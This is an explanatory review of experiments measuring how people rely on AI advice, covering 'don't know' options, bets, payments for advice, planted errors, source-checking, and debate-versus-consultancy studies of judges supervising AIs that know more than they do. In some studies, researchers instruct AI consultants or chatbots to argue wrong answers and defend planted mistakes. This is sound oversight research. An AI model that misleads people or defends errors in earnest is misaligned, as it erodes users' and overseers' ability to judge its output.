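People can also judge an answer they could not have produced. They can notice that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million without knowing either population beforehand, and they can read a source. Kim and colleagues saw this in a preliminary study in which 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. None said they knew any of the answers beforehand. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. A participant first accepted ChatGPT's answer, then checked the sources, saw that the answer was based on the wrong board size and corrected it.

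When participants in that study first worked with ChatGPT, they ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. This is the opposite of the pattern with Theta's bare answers, although the numbers are small. The questions had not been chosen for being ones that people got wrong, and participants could ask ChatGPT to clarify or justify its answers. When people lack the knowledge to answer alone, their agreement may therefore depend heavily on whether they can check the AI's answers.

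Experiments like these are less suited to judging whether people rely on AI too much. Theta was wrong half the time, much less accurate than real systems were even then. Participants had read that it used similar technology to ChatGPT and could be inaccurate, but nobody told them how often it was wrong, and they got no feedback that would let them work it out. Someone who expected Theta to be right on 90 per cent of factual questions, and knew nothing about the human body or the Mariana Trench, had good reason to accept all eight of its answers. Four of those acceptances would count as over-reliance, although accepting every answer would work well for that person if the AI were as accurate as they expected.

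## What else can be measured, in short tests and in conversations?

People who cannot answer a question on their own may agree with an AI because they trust it, because its answer matches a hunch, or because they have no better idea. Researchers can separate these cases more easily if they give participants other ways to respond and record what participants do before answering. Conversations with a chatbot need further measures, since they may not contain a single recommendation for the user to accept or reject.

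### Letting people say they don't know

An experiment that accepts only "yes" or "no" records guesses as if they were beliefs. Suppose 100 people answer a question before they see an AI's advice. If "don't know" is an option, 60 choose it, 25 answer "no" and 15 answer "yes". Without that option, the 60 would guess, and about 30 of them would answer "no", bringing the total of "no" answers to 55. If the AI then recommends "yes", and all 30 guessers and 5 of the other 25 adopt its answer, the switch rate is 64 per cent (35 of 55), although only 20 per cent of the people who believed the answer was "no" changed their minds (5 of 25).

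One drawback of offering a "don't know" option is that people differ in how unsure they have to be before they choose it. Paying for "don't know" sets a common threshold. If a right answer earns 10 cents, "don't know" earns 7 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should answer only when more than 70 per cent sure.

Offering the same payment after the advice can separate guessers who would otherwise all follow the AI. If "don't know" earns 7 cents and a correct answer earns 10, a guesser who thinks the AI is right 55 per cent of the time would decline its answer, and one who thinks it is right 99 per cent of the time would accept it. Researchers could vary the payment to find the point at which each person stops accepting the AI's answer. But some people would take a certain 7 cents over a 75 per cent chance of 10, so the method can make cautious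 participants seem less trusting than they are.

### Bets and confidence ratings

Asking people to choose between two bets largely avoids the problem of caution, because both bets are risky. One pays a dollar if the AI's answer is right, and the other has a known 70 per cent chance of paying a dollar. People who pick the first presumably think the AI's answer is at least 70 per cent likely to be right. A few more choices with different odds narrow down their estimate. The procedure takes time to explain, and it measures what people believe about an answer, which may differ from what they do with it.

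Confidence ratings are quicker and can reveal effects that agreement does not show. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, participants agreed with its wrong answers about equally often whether these came alone or with an explanation and sources. But the explanation and sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was wrong, and by 1.3 points when it was right. This added confidence matters if people act on what they have learned or repeat it to others.

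Participants face no penalty for giving too high a rating, and people use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 6. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups, or between answers from the same person, are safer than comparisons between individuals.

### Paying for the AI's help

Researchers can also let people decide whether to consult the AI, as Kokje and colleagues did in part of their face-matching experiment. Requests for advice show when people want help. But if asking has no downside, someone who can only guess might as well ask, however little they trust the AI.

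A price makes the choice more informative. For someone who cares only about earnings, the most that advice is worth is:

highest price = payment for a right answer × (expected accuracy with the AI − expected accuracy alone)

Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question earns 10 cents. A guesser who thinks the AI is right 80 per cent of the time should pay up to 3 cents for its answer, and one who thinks it is right 60 per cent of the time should pay up to 1 cent. The two would pay different prices even if they agreed with the AI equally often. An expert would pay less for the same AI's answer, so researchers also need to know how well people expect to do alone.

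Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measured how much people value an AI's explanations rather than its answers. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and an AI suggested one. In one experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and earning a different amount, initially 50, for solving it with the suggestion and an explanation. The software adjusted the second offer according to each choice. After five choices, the gap between 100 credits and the latest offer showed how many credits a person would give up for the explanation.

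People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones (95 per cent interval 5 to 29). They gave up about 19 more for a path highlighted on the maze than for one written as directions such as "left, left, up" (10 to 28). They therefore valued an explanation more when it saved them more work. The amounts are less reliable than the differences. If the software followed the formula printed in the paper, the offer to someone who chose the explanation every time would settle near 33 credits instead of falling towards zero, so no one's measured value could exceed about 67.

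In another experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher, because it made checking the suggested path worthwhile. The AI was the same in both halves, so a change in agreement need not mean a change in trust. A larger bonus would have less effect on a question people had no way to look up, such as whether people can dive at Port Royal.

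### Errors that people could catch, and whether they look

It is unfair to call people careless for missing an error they could not have detected. In the mazes, they could detect a wrong suggestion because the path to a wrong exit crossed a wall. One version of the explanation coloured the path blue from the crossing onward, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject advice once an error is obvious enough.

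How many people catch a planted error depends heavily on which error the researchers choose. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested two kinds on 21 people reviewing a chatbot's recommendations for everyday decisions. Six spotted a recommendation that broke a requirement in their instructions, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a linked source. Researchers who had used only the factual error might have concluded that almost everyone over-relies on chatbots.

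A warning about planted errors would make participants unusually alert. Zheng and colleagues did not mention errors in the instructions for their main experiment. They did tell participants to compare each reply with the stated requirements, so the results apply to people who have a reason to check.

Researchers can record whether people try to verify an answer. When Theta's answers came with links to sources, participants opened at least one link in 22 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the type of response. They did so about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. Participants differed widely, as 189 of the 308 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could.

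When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. The links probably helped, but participants chose whether to open them, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Even after opening a source, participants still agreed with Theta 63 per cent of the time.

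Being watched can change how much people check. In the preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud on a video call and checked the sources in 64 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. Software can record clicks without an observer, but a click does not show that someone read the page, and someone who doesn't click may have found the answer in the reply.

### Supervising an AI that knows more than the judge

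Research on how people could supervise highly capable AI systems needs judges who cannot answer the questions on their own. One way to ensure this is to ask about a text that only the AI can read. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge picks an answer. In a consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the judge questions the AI.

Hiding the text from judges gives researchers more control than looking for obscure facts, about which people may hold mistaken beliefs. Researchers can also use the text to establish which answer is right. But the AI's advantage is then access to information, whereas a future system might have the same information as its supervisor and reason about it better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), summarising earlier results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that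 judges did better with debates than with consultancies when the AIs could read a text that the judges could not. When the AIs had no extra information, judges did not consistently do better with debates than when they answered the question directly.

Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar topics instead of a hidden text. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and answered again after a debate or consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges started with a correct general view of the subject and half with a mistaken one.

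Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028), but 42 per cent of judges still sided with the AI that was wrong. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. Part of the gain from debates may not come from the arguments, because judges who start below 50 per cent and guess again will move up towards it. Guessing would not take them beyond 50 per cent, but the size of this effect is unknown because no group answered twice without hearing arguments. With roughly 100 judges in each condition, the 9-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

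Accuracy near 50 per cent after a consultancy doesn't show whether judges relied on the AI. If the AI argues for the right answer half the time, judges who always believe it will be right in half of the cases, and so will judges who ignore it and guess between two answers. Measuring how often judges agree with the AI when it is right, and separately when it is wrong, would distinguish the two groups.

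In the same study, consultants influenced the AI judges even though overall accuracy hardly changed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its overall accuracy went from 51.5 to 48 per cent after consultancies. Accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent for the versions that researchers had instructed to hold a correct general belief, and rose from 11 to 21 per cent for those with a false belief, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

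Confidence ratings helped to identify the better judgments here. After debates, the human judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time. When they were at least 75 per cent confident, they were right 74 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent improved accuracy by only one percentage point and left just 28 per cent of the judgments. A supervisor who accepted only confident verdicts would therefore make fewer mistakes but leave most questions undecided.

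*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates with consultancies, in which the judge hears from just one AI, on claims about COVID-19. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debates led to higher accuracy and fewer harmful changes of mind. Consultancies tended to make judges more confident whether they were right or wrong, so high confidence after a consultancy may be a poor sign of accuracy.

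In another design, researchers tell some participants how accurate the AI is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with help from a good, middling or poor AI. The good one improved their results whether or not they knew its quality. With the poor one, people did worse than they had alone only if they did not know its quality. Those people therefore over-relied on the AI because they expected too much of it, which researchers could not have established from agreement alone.

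In real use, people often know that an AI makes some mistakes but not where they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied judges in this position, overseeing an AI they knew was usually right, and found that giving them useful help was difficult.

### Why conversations do not fit the paradigm

All these designs have a clear moment when the advice arrives, even if an exchange of arguments precedes the final answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary conversations with language models have no such moment. A user may ask for ideas, reject some, rephrase the request and build on what comes back. By the end, neither the user nor a researcher may be able to tell whose idea the result was. The model can also influence how the user frames a problem without recommending anything.

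A reply can be partly right, and people can accept only part of it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between options A and B. A model may offer arguments for both, or recommend A for several reasons. If the user finds the reasons for A convincing but still chooses B, the choice doesn't count as reliance when reliance is measured by agreement, although the reply may have shaped the decision. When people ask for career advice or emotional support, there is often no correct answer to compare with the model's.

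The proposed measures are mostly suggestions for future work, but two experiments from 2026 tried versions of some of them. Zheng and colleagues had people review prepared chatbot replies. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did while chatting with a language model.

| Difficulty | Proposed measures | Tried in these two experiments? |
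|---|---|---|
| Influence builds up over many turns | How much of the AI's output the user has adopted at each stage, and the influence of each turn | No |
| A reply can be partly right | Edit distance, similarity in meaning, acceptance of each part | Partly: Zheng and colleagues measured acceptance by paragraph, and Liu and colleagues counted planted errors that survived in people's work |
| Fluent writing can hide mistakes | Reliance on right and wrong output, records of checking | Yes, in both |
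| There may be no correct answer | Whether users reach their goals, their well-being, their later behaviour | No |

Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the text. It is easy to calculate but can mislead about reliance. Suppose a chatbot writes a plan for installing a lock within a week, but recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive. One user finds a faster supplier and changes only "two weeks" to "three days". Another rewrites every sentence but keeps the late delivery. The first user's edit distance is much smaller, which suggests far more reliance on the chatbot, even though that user corrected its mistake and the second did not.

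For questions without a correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. Relying on the AI is appropriate if the person gets the result they wanted, and over-reliance if they do not. Under-reliance means failing without the AI when relying on it would have brought success. These definitions apply to almost any use of a chatbot, but they make the classification depend partly on luck. Someone who follows reckless career advice and happens to prosper has relied appropriately, while someone who follows sound advice and is unlucky has over-relied. Identifying under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the person had relied on the AI, which in practice means comparing groups with and without it.

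### Using a reply whole or in parts

Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Each decision came with three requirements. The chatbot's reply had one paragraph per requirement, and participants could open the sources behind every paragraph. Of the 540 replies, 360 contained one planted fault, a recommendation that broke a requirement, such as a lock that would arrive too late.

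Half of the participants first answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and the reply then followed those preferences. Participants could use the reply unchanged, or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write what they would ask for.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound replies used unchanged | 61% | 76% |
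| Faulty replies used unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% |
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Replies for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% |
| Confidence in using the reply unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |

The differences were statistically significant except those for faulty paragraphs and sources. People who had answered questions used more replies unchanged, both sound and faulty. The gap between sound and faulty replies was almost the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 percentage points, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting but not much better or worse at telling the two apart.

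A measure based on whole replies counts people as having resisted the chatbot's mistake if they asked for any change, even if they missed the fault. Without questions, people used 39 per cent of faulty replies unchanged, but they left the faulty paragraph alone in 57 per cent. In the 18 per cent that make up the difference, they asked for a change elsewhere in the reply and missed the fault.

The reason can be seen in the written requests, where many participants asked for a different option as a matter of taste. Such requests were less common among people whose preferences the chatbot had already asked about (11 per cent of replies, compared with 19 per cent). Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the replies suited people better. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this better fit from the effect of having answered questions.

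But personalisation does not make it reasonable to accept a lock that arrives too late. Among people who had answered the chatbot's questions, 72 per cent left the faulty paragraph unchanged when it concerned something the chatbot had asked about, compared with 59 per cent when it did not. They may have felt that the chatbot had already dealt with that part. Ratings of trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly between people who had answered questions and those who had not, so this is another case where acceptance rose without a detectable rise in trust.

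At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. They said they had noticed 162 of the 360 faults and had suspected something in 84 other cases.

| What participants said afterwards | Faulty replies | Faulty paragraph left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | 162 | 24% |
| Suspected something was wrong | 84 | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% |

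A vague suspicion made almost no difference to what people did. Even some who said they had noticed the fault kept the paragraph, though a few may have recognised it only after the researchers pointed it out. Asking people what they noticed can therefore distinguish those who missed a problem from those who saw it but didn't act on it, but researchers have to ask after the decision, when memory is less reliable.

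The exchange was only a limited conversation, because participants sent a request that the researchers had written, and the chatbot never responded to the changes participants asked for. These limits let the researchers know exactly what each person had read and where the fault was.

### Copying, editing and asking back

Liu and colleagues let 77 participants have real conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 while working on three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make particular mistakes and defend them if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of these mistakes that ended up in a participant's work.

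For the survival task, each person ranked one set of items with the chatbot and another without it. The researchers measured how far each ranking was from that of experts and calculated how much worse people did with the chatbot:

over-reliance score = (person's extra error − smallest extra error in the group) ÷ (largest extra error − smallest extra error)

This measure compares people with and without a chatbot, but its scaling makes the score hard to interpret. If the extra errors in a group range from −10 to 60, someone who does equally well with and without the chatbot has an extra error of 0 and a score of 0.14 (10 ÷ 70). If the range were −40 to 60, the same person would score 0.4. The score can rank people within one experiment, but a person can score 0.4 even if the chatbot did not mislead them.

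Software recorded each participant's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers divided these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a machine-learning model to group similar sequences. They then looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low over-reliance scores. When planning the trip, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, while people with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. People with low scores also tended to read the task closely before using the chatbot.

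In the survival task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot before ranking each item, while those with low scores read its reply and then ranked several items on their own. Follow-up questions may not be a sign of caution. Nine people with high scores paused and then wrote questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They acted on their doubts, but they consulted only the chatbot. Some participants described being persuaded by its replies.

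Such records could reveal a problem before there is a final answer to score. The evidence so far is thin, since some patterns come from fewer than ten people, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict over-reliance. Copying was also bound to go with higher over-reliance scores on the trip task, because the copied text contained the planted mistakes. With a more accurate chatbot, copying might just save time, and a 15-minute limit encourages it.

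### Choosing an AI when no answer is correct

Some questions have no correct answer, so researchers can't plant mistakes in the AI's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment in which 121 people completed a questionnaire that measured their values, then read about eight personal dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisors and chose the advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

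The first advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite. Participants chose the third advisor most often, in 40 per cent of cases, followed by the first (31 per cent) and the second (29 per cent).

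People may therefore want to consult an AI that disagrees with them, perhaps to hear another side. An agreement rate would not show this, because it covers only what happens after a recommendation is given, not why someone sought it. However, the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask people what they would do. Someone who values friendship may still think that the presentation should come first, and the advisor that seemed to disagree with that person would in fact have agreed.

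Participants then imagined using the same advisors for new tasks, and this time they could refuse all three. The refusal rate was 12 per cent when the advisor would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The 12 and 38 per cent figures are directly comparable because they cover the same six tasks, which included answering a hostile comment and screening job applicants, but drafting involved different tasks. Participants also no longer preferred the advisor that recommended the opposite option, and no other advisor was clearly the favourite.

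These choices measure how much control people are willing to give an AI, which neither agreement nor a general trust rating captures. Someone may want an AI's opinion on an apology but still refuse to let it send one. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and participants had not seen how the advisors would handle them. They might hand over more or less than they said if they had a real message to write and little time.
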